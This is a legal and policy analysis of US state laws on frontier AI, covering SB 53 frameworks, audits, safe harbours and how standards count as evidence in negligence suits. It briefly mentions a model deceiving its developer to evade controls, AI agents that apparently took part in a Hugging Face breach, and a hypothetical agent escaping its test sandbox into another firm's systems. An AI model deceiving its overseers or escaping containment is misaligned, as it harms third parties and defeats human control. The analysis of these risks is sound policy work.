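SB 53 also gives standards two smaller roles. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the substitute then violates California law if it fails to do so. NIST guidance could become binding this way, but the October 2026 practices are unlikely to, because they let developers decide whether to share information beyond what the law already requires. The state's Department of Technology must also advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions of frontier models and developers still reflect widely accepted standards.

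### Whether the law rewards vague wording

Developers have a fairly clear incentive to be vague, because a loose commitment satisfies the same disclosure duty as a precise one and is harder to violate. OpenAI's framework uses several verbs for the standards and practices it mentions.

| Standard or practice | OpenAI's wording | What an official could check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | "informed by" | Very little, since a company can learn from a text and reject most of it |
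| METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, and industry best practices | "draws on" | Very little, for the same reason |
| ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701, on information security, cloud services and privacy | "aligned with" | Whether the security programme contains the main controls in these standards |
| SOC 2 Type II, an outside report on how well a company's controls worked over a period | "supported by" | Whether the evaluations took place and what they covered |

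None of these phrases is as strong as "complies with". The wording is firmest for ordinary information security and loosest for the documents written for AI. Fear of penalties could explain this pattern, but so could the difficulty of establishing that a company has followed the AI documents. It is much easier to establish that a company controls access to its servers than that it has followed NIST's advice to set a risk tolerance.

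A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, such as Anthropic, could promise in its framework to keep the certificate. This would give customers a definite commitment, but the developer would risk a penalty if the certificate lapsed. SB 53 does not penalize developers for leaving the promise out.

The way the two companies organise their documents is stronger evidence of caution. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, while its Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets those requirements. Both companies can therefore make their more ambitious promises outside the documents enforceable under SB 53.

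OpenAI gives an innocent reason for having two documents: the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. Keeping the documents separate may also protect the companies less than it seems to. The Act prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. It also defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so an attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy like the Preparedness Framework is one too. A court might well answer that the company only has to comply with the framework it designated.

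A thin set of protocols would meet the Act's definition of a framework, and the Act does not require the protocols to be adequate. But a document without any protocols would hardly meet the definition, so ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) probably goes too far in claiming that a company could in effect say it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant.

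Developers can also remove a commitment they find inconvenient. If the change is material, they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic argues that SB 53 stops developers from quietly abandoning commitments once models become more capable or competition intensifies. ARI objects that a company can still discard them, even at the expense of public safety. Both are right, because the Act requires developers to disclose material changes but doesn't prevent them from making those changes. A developer could also weaken a safeguard, release a model and publish the explanation four weeks later.

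Other laws, however, give developers a reason to be specific. A developer that has signed the EU's Code must give the AI Office measurable risk tiers and specific security goals, so it has already written precise rules and might as well publish some of them in California. Still, the Code requires it to publish only a summary, and SB 53 permits redactions for trade secrets and security.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

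New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled partly on California's. All three states use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The table shows the law in each state as of late November 2026.

| Law | Main duty | Outside audit | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the use of standards | Not required | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a more detailed framework | Not required | From 1 January 2027 |
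| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and undergo audits | Every year | Signed on 6 July 2026; audits from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register with the state | Regulated but not required | Registration from 1 January 2029, unless the state brings it forward |

New York will require a more detailed framework than California, and incident reports within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Kodama and Chen find the two laws otherwise quite similar. The New York bill that ARI praised in November 2025 was stronger. It would have required developers to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, which is a safety requirement, though an imprecise one. Kodama and Chen's comparison suggests that this requirement was not in the Act Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December.

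Illinois has gone furthest on verification, with an audit duty that Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls the first of its kind for large frontier developers. OpenAI endorsed the bill and released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed it. The framework is enforceable in California because OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53, although Mondaq describes it as voluntary.

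Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits. An auditor needs criteria definite enough that a second auditor would reach the same finding, such as "two people approve every transfer of weights." "Informed by ISO 42001" is too vague to meet that test. If the criteria come mainly from the developer's own framework, the audit will be only as demanding as that framework.

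Audits could make frameworks clearer or vaguer. Auditors who refuse to approve commitments that nobody can check would push developers to word them precisely. But if auditors skip those commitments, a developer can make its audit easier by deleting anything specific. Illinois could help by requiring auditors to list the commitments they could not test. Published standards could also supply common criteria, mostly for procedures and security.

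An early version of SB 53, as a California Assembly committee described it, would have required large developers to undergo annual third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers removed it to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis.

California now regulates AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. Under AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register. Applicants must submit an operating procedure "referencing applicable standards", including those of ISO and NIST, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. That wording gives auditors almost as much discretion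 as SB 53 gives developers, since a procedure can reference a standard without following it closely.

AB 1405 is stricter about independence. Auditors may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not review their own earlier work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the past twelve months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. A companion law, SB 813, adds a voluntary tier of state-credentialed verification organisations. An executive order of 18 September moves some deadlines under the two laws about a year earlier.

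METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows why independence is hard to achieve. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run its models. METR also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, a practice that the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA advises developers to avoid. The investigation wasn't a compliance audit, so AB 1405 would not have governed it. But few outside auditors could afford that expense without charging it to the company under review.

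### Disclosure as a source of evidence

In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers: rules written too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious harm. The case for SB 53 rests on this dilemma. The law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while the government checks their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a more demanding bill.

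Singer and colleagues say that early choices, including how detailed frameworks are and how officials sort through information about incidents, will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also call for a stronger system of outside evaluation and say that US policy should not end with SB 53.

The people who wrote the study know the law well, but some have ties to organisations it affects. Tino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Both did their work on the study before moving.

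Disclosure has already helped work on standards. Ziosi and colleagues could compare developers' frameworks with the ISO risk standards in 2025 only because the companies had published those frameworks. However, the frameworks were voluntary, so the example shows the value of publication more than the value of SB 53. Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer choose to publish nothing.

Much of the other evidence is not public, because incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised and aggregated information about incidents every year, but a standards committee might learn little from it about which controls failed and why.

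The definition of a critical safety incident further limits the evidence. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. SB 53 therefore required a report on the Hugging Face breach only if the conduct of OpenAI's agents fitted the fourth category. The EU's Code, by contrast, covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

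ARI calls SB 53 a good first step and objects mainly to copying it as a federal law. It points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act's provisions for verification are indeed limited. It protects employees who report violations but does not give officials a right to inspect a model or a company's internal records. ARI adds that a developer that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed model has no duty under the Act to reduce it, unless the developer wrote that duty into its framework.

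ARI's argument is stronger where lawmakers can easily act on what they learn. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can tighten SB 53 as evidence comes in. Congress might take years to amend a federal version, and if that version also overrode state laws, a temporary lack of safety requirements could become permanent. Singer and colleagues' defence therefore suits a state experiment much better than a federal law that no agency can update.

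OpenAI's own account also supports part of ARI's criticism. The company wrote in 2026 that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks, and it called for democratically accountable standards and independent verification.

California may set its own baseline standards without waiting for Congress. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that the state set these standards instead of leaving them to the companies. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and that the state could order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. If it did, a developer could no longer comply with California law just by describing its approach to standards, because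 it would have to meet at least the state's minimum.

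## State laws that make compliance a defence

California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own promises but offers it no protection for following a standard. Texas and, briefly, Colorado tried laws under which following a recognised standard helps a company avoid liability. The value of such a safe harbour depends on three details that summaries of these laws often leave unclear: what else the company must do, who has to prove it, and whose lawsuits the safe harbour blocks.

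### The Texas defence

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or TRAIGA, took effect on 1 January 2026. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes its defence as a safe harbour for "substantial compliance" with a recognised risk framework, and Fryc calls it an affirmative defence for companies that comply with NIST's framework. The text is narrower. A court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant "discovers a violation" in one of four ways:

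- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework

Following the NIST framework is therefore not enough on its own to establish the defence. It is required only when a company finds the violation through an internal review, and a company that finds it through testing does not need to follow any framework.

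Suppose a team at a company tunes its shopping chatbot to encourage customers to buy stolen goods, and compliance staff discover this in a yearly review. The company has a defence if it substantially follows the NIST profile. If it follows no recognised framework, it has no defence based on the review, although it would have one if a red-team test had revealed the same behaviour. If the company first learns of the problem from the attorney general, even full compliance with the NIST profile doesn't help unless a court accepts the attorney general's letter as "feedback", which the law's wording doesn't clearly rule out.

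TRAIGA does not use the term "affirmative defence" for this provision or specify who must prove it. A court would probably expect the defendant to show how it discovered the violation, since it has the records. The Act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care until the state shows otherwise, but this presumption gives defendants little protection because most of the prohibitions depend on intent rather than care.

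Most of the provisions apply only to intentional conduct. For example, they forbid private companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The main exception is a rule on biometric identifiers such as face scans. A developer whose model unexpectedly helps a stranger attack a hospital has violated none of these provisions. The defence also depends on a company discovering its own violation, so it best suits a large company in which one team may intentionally break the rules without the others knowing.

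The attorney general must also give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation and documents the fix in that time. The defence therefore matters most for violations that cannot be fixed, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA, and the defence applies only to those suits. It does not protect a company if an injured person sues for negligence. Licensing agencies can impose further sanctions of up to $100,000, but only on a company already found in violation, so a successful defence prevents those too.

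### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 act included both a duty and a defence. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme aligned with a recognised framework.

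The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) set stricter conditions for the defence than Texas did. A company had to discover the violation through feedback it had encouraged, red-teaming or internal review, and then cure it. However it found the violation, it also had to be otherwise in compliance with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated. The act explicitly placed the burden of proof on the company. As in Texas, the defence applied only against the attorney general.

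No company ever used the defence in the Colorado AI Act, because the state replaced the act before it took effect. The legislature postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, as Scace reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

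The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), names no technical standard and contains no compliance defence. It also drops the general duty of care, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* points out. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about matters such as a job or a loan, and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. Because a company either sends that explanation or doesn't, it has less need of a standard to work out what the law requires.

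Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, though the attorney general can refuse the cure period for knowing or repeated violations. Companies do not need a risk framework to qualify, so for first mistakes they get much of the protection of the old defence at a lower cost.

The new act does not change product liability law, and complying with it is no defence under any other law. The act will seldom affect a frontier developer's general chatbot, because it excludes a chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for such decisions and whose use policy forbids them.

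### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California came closest to protecting AI developers from injury lawsuits. Early drafts of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. A certified developer would have had some protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

Accounts of that protection differ, partly because the bill kept changing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called it "civil immunity". The law firm Pillsbury described it as an affirmative defence that did not cover intentional misconduct. The legislative tracker Plural Policy summarises a 2025 draft as creating a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care, provided the model was certified at the time of the injury. A plaintiff who could prove carelessness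 could still win under a rebuttable presumption, but not under immunity.

By June 2026, California's SB 813 had been changed so that a state commission would write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists no tort defence among the bill's provisions. Several technology trade associations opposed this version.

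The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission as well. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating the independent verification organisations, but developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to follow such a standard does not create liability by itself.

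That clause concerns whether an audit took place, not what it found, so it can help either side. A developer could use the audit to show that an outsider examined its controls, and a plaintiff could use it to show that the developer ignored a warning. Because audits are voluntary, a developer that expects a bad report has some reason not to commission one.

### Ohio's model and the bills that extend it

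Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, which concerns data breaches, is the model for compliance defences. A business sued in tort by breach victims for poor security has an affirmative defence if it maintained and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 series. A small business with little sensitive data can have a simpler programme than a bank.

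Unlike the Texas defence, Ohio's can be used against private plaintiffs, but only against tort claims and not, for instance, contract claims. There is little evidence of its use in court, and no prominent case seems to have been decided on it in eight years. Perhaps most cases settle, or businesses find conformity hard to prove without a full trial, but supporters of similar AI laws cannot point to a record of success.

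Several state bills would extend the idea to AI. Fryc described those in the table as pending in early 2026, and it is unclear whether any has advanced since.

| Bill | Standard named | Protection | Burden of proof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 | "Industry best practices" for developers; external standards for deployers | Safe harbour from product liability suits | Unclear, probably on the company | Pending in early 2026 |
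| Washington HB 2157 | NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001; deployers may also use a similarly rigorous standard | Presumption that the company complies with the bill | On whoever disputes compliance | Pending in early 2026 |
| New York S 1169 | NIST's framework or one that the attorney general designates | Unclear; the bill makes a conforming risk policy mandatory, and Fryc groups it with bills that add a safe harbour | Unclear | Pending in early 2026 |

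The Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills matter most to injured people because they would block or weaken private lawsuits. To qualify for this protection, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practices and send the state attorney general a data sheet on intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-team results. Submitting the data sheet would not ensure that anyone checks it. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, "industry best practices" might mean little more than what those companies already do, so they would largely set the standard for their own defence.

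### One accident under the enacted laws

A hypothetical developer follows NIST's framework and its Generative AI Profile closely. It sells an AI agent to water companies in Texas, Colorado, California and Ohio. In each state the agent misreads a sensor and doubles the dose of a treatment chemical, and 40 customers fall ill. The agent also posts customers' bank details on a public website.

In Texas, the attorney general would have no case under TRAIGA's intent-based prohibitions because the developer did not intend any of this, so the developer would not need the defence. The customers can sue for negligence. TRAIGA does not protect the developer from those claims, although the developer can offer its NIST programme as evidence of care.

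Neither Colorado's 2024 act nor its replacement would help the developer. The 2024 act concerned discrimination, and the replacement concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether to give someone a loan. The customers can rely on ordinary product liability law.

**California.** A NIST programme has no special status under SB 813. If an outside auditor had examined the agent under a standard identified by the state, either side could use the audit as evidence. Under the bill's 2025 drafts, a certificate for the agent might instead have defeated the customers' claims. AB 316, which Newsom signed in 2025, also bars the developer from arguing in its defence that the agent caused the harm autonomously, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* explains.

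Ohio's 2018 law does not cover the illnesses. It might cover the exposed bank details, but its list was written before NIST's AI framework existed, so the developer would need a separate cybersecurity programme that conforms to one of the listed frameworks.

The customers who fell ill can sue in all four states, and none of these statutes gives the developer a defence against them.

### The argument for safe harbours

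Developers do not know what reasonable care requires for a frontier model, because courts have decided so few cases. Supporters of safe harbours argue that this uncertainty leads companies to spend money on legal caution, or to hold back useful products, when they could be improving safety. They also argue that more companies would follow a published standard if doing so gave them legal protection, and that this would prevent enough harm to outweigh what the public loses when some lawsuits fail.

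A safe harbour removes developers' uncertainty about liability only if the standard is definite, and NIST's framework is not. The certificates proposed in the 2025 drafts of SB 813 would have offered more certainty, because a developer would have known before any accident whether it had one.

A safe harbour would plausibly lead more companies to adopt standards, especially smaller ones that currently ignore them. The effect on frontier developers would probably be weaker. Anthropic already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and OpenAI cites NIST's framework, so the safe harbour would partly reward them for things they do anyway.

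The most doubtful claim is that safe harbours reduce harm overall. If a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent $5 million in expected harm, a developer that has to pay for the harm will buy it. But if a safe harbour covers that harm and the standard doesn't require the safeguard, the developer saves $2 million by leaving it out, and other people bear the $5 million. Until someone updates the standard, liability for that harm gives the developer no reason to do more than the standard requires.

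How much victims lose depends on how strict the standard is. A developer that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence even without a safe harbour, so if the standard demands as much as reasonable care does, the safe harbour mostly saves the developer the trouble and risk of a trial. If the standard demands less, people injured by careless developers go uncompensated. Victims also lose if the safe harbour blocks claims that do not require proof of carelessness, such as some product liability claims.

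Another weakness is that neither Texas nor Ohio requires anyone to check a company's programme before the company relies on the defence. A court examines the programme only after something has gone wrong, when most of the evidence is in the company's own files.

### Designing a narrower safe harbour

A rebuttable presumption in favour of developers that comply with a standard still gives them a reason to do more than the standard requires, because a plaintiff can win by showing that the developer left out a cheap and obvious safeguard. But if plaintiffs don't have good access to the developer's test results and internal messages, the presumption could work almost like immunity.

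Independent audits would deal with the lack of verification if the auditors could be strict without losing business. SB 813 lets a verification organisation take money from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but a strict auditor could still lose the next contract. In *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation raised a different concern about the 2025 proposal, that lawmakers might decide too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance. That concern is strongest for loss of control, where even a fully independent auditor has no agreed test to apply.

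Lawmakers could also exclude severe harm from the defence. The early version of SB 813 that Pillsbury describes excluded only intentional misconduct, so a certified developer might have used the defence after a catastrophe. Excluding severe harm makes sense for frontier AI because no standard yet limits the risk of such harm. But even without the defence, a developer with $10 billion in assets that causes $100 billion in damage can pay only a tenth of the claims. Compulsory insurance could raise that share somewhat, although insurers would be unlikely to cover the full amount.

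A much narrower safe harbour, tied to a specific control and the failure it is meant to prevent, would be the easiest to defend. For example, a developer that protects its model weights according to a detailed security standard and passes an independent audit could have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if someone steals them. An auditor can check encryption and access logs, which is also the premise of Ohio's approach to ordinary data. The same developer would get no protection for releasing a model that helps people build weapons, because no comparable requirement exists for an auditor to check.

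## Standards as evidence in American negligence and product liability cases

The safe harbours that states have enacted do not affect most lawsuits over harm from AI. Those suits fall under ordinary tort law, which consists mostly of rules that state courts have developed on when an injured person can recover money from whoever caused the injury. In nearly every state, either side can show the jury a technical standard, but the jury can usually still find against a company that followed it or in favour of one that ignored it.

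### What a negligence claim requires

A plaintiff who claims negligence has to prove five things:

- the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty to take care
- the defendant breached that duty by taking less than reasonable care
- the harm would not have happened without the breach
- the harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless
- the plaintiff suffered a loss that negligence law compensates

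Standards mainly matter for the second element, breach. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, proposed a test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Judges seldom ask jurors to calculate anything, but lawyers on both sides argue over this comparison.

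### The tugs without radios

Hand had dealt with industry practice fifteen years earlier. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs' masters had missed an evening forecast of stronger winds because their own radios did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter because of the morning forecast. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, but could argue that most of the trade did not either. In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) answered that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts "must in the end say what is required".

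Hand found that the industry had no custom on radios, because one company supplied them and the rest relied on their crews to have them. Lawyers nonetheless often cite the case as one in which a court overruled an industry's custom. Hand also dismissed a federal statute on ships' radios as irrelevant, because it covered transmitters, for calling for help, and these tugs had needed receivers. A developer could face the same problem if it defended its containment of an AI agent by citing a certificate for protecting customers' data.

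### Custom, standards and statutes

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises tort law in its Restatements, which are not law but are often followed by courts. *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) reports that the Third Restatement treats compliance with custom as evidence of care, and a departure from custom that increases risk as evidence of negligence. Neither is conclusive, and a jury may disregard the custom entirely.

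The Third Restatement treats private standards and government recommendations like custom only if the evidence shows that they are equivalent to it. A standard that nobody follows doesn't show what careful companies normally do, but it may still help a jury, for example by showing that engineers knew of a precaution.

By contrast, a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Accepted excuses include confusing requirements and cases where obeying the statute would have been more dangerous than breaking it.

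| Source of the rule | If the defendant followed it | If the defendant departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry custom | Evidence of care | Evidence of negligence, if the departure increased the risk |
| Voluntary standard or agency recommendation | Treated like custom if shown to be equivalent to one | Treated like custom if shown to be equivalent to one |
| Statute or regulation | Evidence of care, unless the statute makes compliance a defence | Negligence in most states, unless excused |
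| The defendant's own written rules | Usually weak evidence of care | Admissible in some cases, depending on the circumstances |

If a legislature adopts a private standard as law, breaking the standard can also be negligence per se. Proposals such as ARI's would therefore change private lawsuits as well as government enforcement, because a plaintiff could rely on a breach of the federal minimum without showing that the breach was unreasonable.

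California's SB 53 is a less certain basis for such a claim. It addresses catastrophes, so a company that lost $40 million would struggle to show that the law was meant to prevent the type of accident that caused its loss.

Kritchevsky finds no good explanation for treating statutes so differently from standards. Safety experts may know more about a hazard than legislators do, and a statute can be just as outdated as a custom. She would treat violations of both as evidence and leave the decision to the jury, unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise. Her point about expertise is persuasive for AI, where legislators rely heavily on technical advice. But a legislature is accountable to the people who may be hurt, while developers can write much of a private standard themselves.

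Under the Third Restatement, compliance with a statute is not conclusive proof of care, partly because of a similar concern about influence, that lawmakers may pay too little attention to potential victims. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, observes that many scholars consider the law on how statutes affect tort claims a muddle, so developers shouldn't expect every state to apply these rules the same way.

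### Why a departure usually weighs more than compliance

Evidence that a company did less than its competitors tends to settle questions that evidence of following custom raises, such as whether a better precaution was practical and whether the company could have known about it. Clarence Morris, a legal scholar whose work influenced the Restatements, gave three reasons: holding the company liable probably won't force a whole industry to change, its competitors have shown that the precaution is feasible, and the company either failed to learn of the precaution or knowingly left it out.

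A defendant can still explain a departure from custom by showing that it dealt with the risk in another way, or that the reason for the custom did not apply. For example, a developer that kept its agents on computers with no network connection would not need to monitor their internet traffic.

Into the late 1950s, most courts did not let juries see safety codes that lacked the force of law. In 1934 a federal appeals court refused to admit the National Electrical Safety Code, reasoning that it only expressed its compilers' opinions on a developing science. Courts became more receptive from the 1960s, as evidence rules loosened and judges recognised that a safety code represents more than one author's view. The New Jersey Supreme Court, for example, approved the use of construction safety manuals that the industry generally recognised and accepted.

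The old objection still partly applies to AI standards, because the science is changing and experts disagree. A judge today would probably admit a well-known document such as NIST's framework, but a defendant could tell the jury that a method published six months before the accident was not yet generally accepted.

Formal standards are not conclusive evidence, even when courts admit them. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry or government standards is evidence of ordinary care but "not conclusive". A federal appeals court stated the same rule for industry standards in *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), according to the list of later citations in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*.

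Medicine was long the main exception, because courts generally judged doctors by what other doctors did. But in 2024 the American Law Institute completed a restatement on medical malpractice under which customary practice informs but does not determine the standard of care, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. Frontier developers would therefore find it hard to argue that they are a profession whose own practices should set the standard of care.

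### An invented accident

In a hypothetical case set in 2027, a developer tests how well an agent can find weaknesses in computer networks. The developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows most of the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The agent escapes the test environment and enters the systems of a logistics company, which loses $40 million.

The developer had left out one recommended safeguard, a monitored gateway for the agent's network traffic. The gateway would have cost $0.5 million a year and cut the yearly probability of such an accident from 3% to 1%.

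To apply Hand's test, the jury compares the cost of the gateway with the expected loss it would have prevented. The gateway lowers the annual probability of a $40 million loss by two percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by $0.8 million a year. Since that is more than the gateway's cost of $0.5 million, leaving it out was negligent.

If the gateway had cost $1.2 million a year, leaving it out would not have been negligent under the test, because it would have prevented only $0.8 million in expected losses. That figure is $40 million multiplied by the 2-percentage-point reduction in risk. Multiplying by the full 3% would give $1.2 million, but it would wrongly blame the developer for the 1% risk that would have remained with the gateway in place.

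The answer depends heavily on the estimates. At $0.5 million, the gateway is worth buying only if it lowers the probability by more than 1.25 percentage points. The relevant loss is the one the developer could have foreseen, which may differ from the one that occurred. If the agent could just as easily have entered a hospital or a bank, and the average foreseeable loss was $100 million, the gateway would have prevented $2 million in expected losses a year and been worth buying even at $1.2 million.

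In a real trial, each side's experts would dispute these figures. AI standards would help them very little, because the standards recommend safeguards without estimating how much each one reduces the probability of an accident. Airlines and nuclear plants have much longer records of failures for estimating such numbers.

In its defense, the developer would show the jury its certificate and the practices it followed, which are some evidence that it took safety seriously. But the auditor who issued the certificate may not have evaluated the decision to omit the gateway. The other NIST practices would help the developer more if they addressed the same risk. For instance, strict limits on the agent's access might have made the gateway less necessary.

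The logistics company would use the standards against the developer by pointing out that three federal agencies had recommended a monitored gateway, without the qualifier "where possible" found in some of their other advice. The developer followed most of the same document, so it can't easily claim that it didn't know about the precaution. If the company could also show that four of five frontier developers used such gateways, it would have evidence of a custom as well as a recommendation. Without that evidence, the jury would have to decide how much a voluntary document matters when much of the industry ignores it.

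A developer that follows most of a standard may therefore look worse for omitting one item than a developer that has never read the standard. This could discourage a cautious legal department from adopting only part of a standard, but not knowing the standard is a poor defence for a company that builds frontier models.

### Causation and purely financial loss

Negligence alone does not make the developer liable. The logistics company must also show that the gateway would more likely than not have prevented the accident, which is the usual test in civil cases. If the gateway would have lowered the probability of an accident from 3% to 1%, and the remaining 1% consists of accidents that would have happened even with the gateway, it would have prevented two out of every three accidents, which meets the test. If it would have lowered the probability only to 2%, it would have prevented one in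 three, and the statistics alone would favor the developer.

Courts prefer specific evidence to such percentages. The agent's logs might show that it left through a connection the gateway would have blocked, or that it used a stolen password on a route the gateway didn't cover. The October practices include preserving logs after an incident, so a developer that follows them may preserve the evidence that decides the case, whether in its favor or against it.

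The type of loss is a separate obstacle, because courts in negligence cases generally do not compensate purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury to a person or damage to property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by charterers who lost the use of a ship they did not own after a dry dock damaged its propeller. In 2019 the California Supreme Court likewise rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost income after a large gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no property damage. One reason for the rule is that a single accident can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people.

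If the agent burnt out the logistics company's server cooling system, the company could claim for the equipment and the income it lost as a result. If the $40 million consists only of missed deliveries and investigators' fees, the claim could fail entirely. Courts disagree on whether deleted or corrupted data counts as damaged property. They also sometimes allow claims for purely financial losses. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let employees sue a medical centre in negligence after criminals stole their personal data from its computers.

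This rule weakens incentives much as a safe harbour can. If the logistics company can't recover any of its loss, the developer saves nothing in damages by buying the gateway. For cyber accidents that cause mainly financial harm, the threat of negligence suits may therefore be too weak to make developers follow a standard.

### Whether voluntary standards already have legal force

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) claims that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law. It reads the tugboat case as showing that courts judge companies by reasonable practice rather than common practice. It also cites NIST's Generative AI Profile, which suggests that organisations have a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risks. Frontier developers acknowledge such risks and can afford the precautions, and several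 of them promised the White House in 2023 to develop and adopt shared standards. From this, the paper concludes that a developer without such a plan would breach its duty of care and be liable for any resulting damages.

The argument goes too far. Hand held that a court may demand more care than an industry takes, not that it must demand whatever a government agency recommends, and the tugboat case did not involve a voluntary written standard. A court that can reject common practice can also find a NIST recommendation unnecessary or badly suited to the case.

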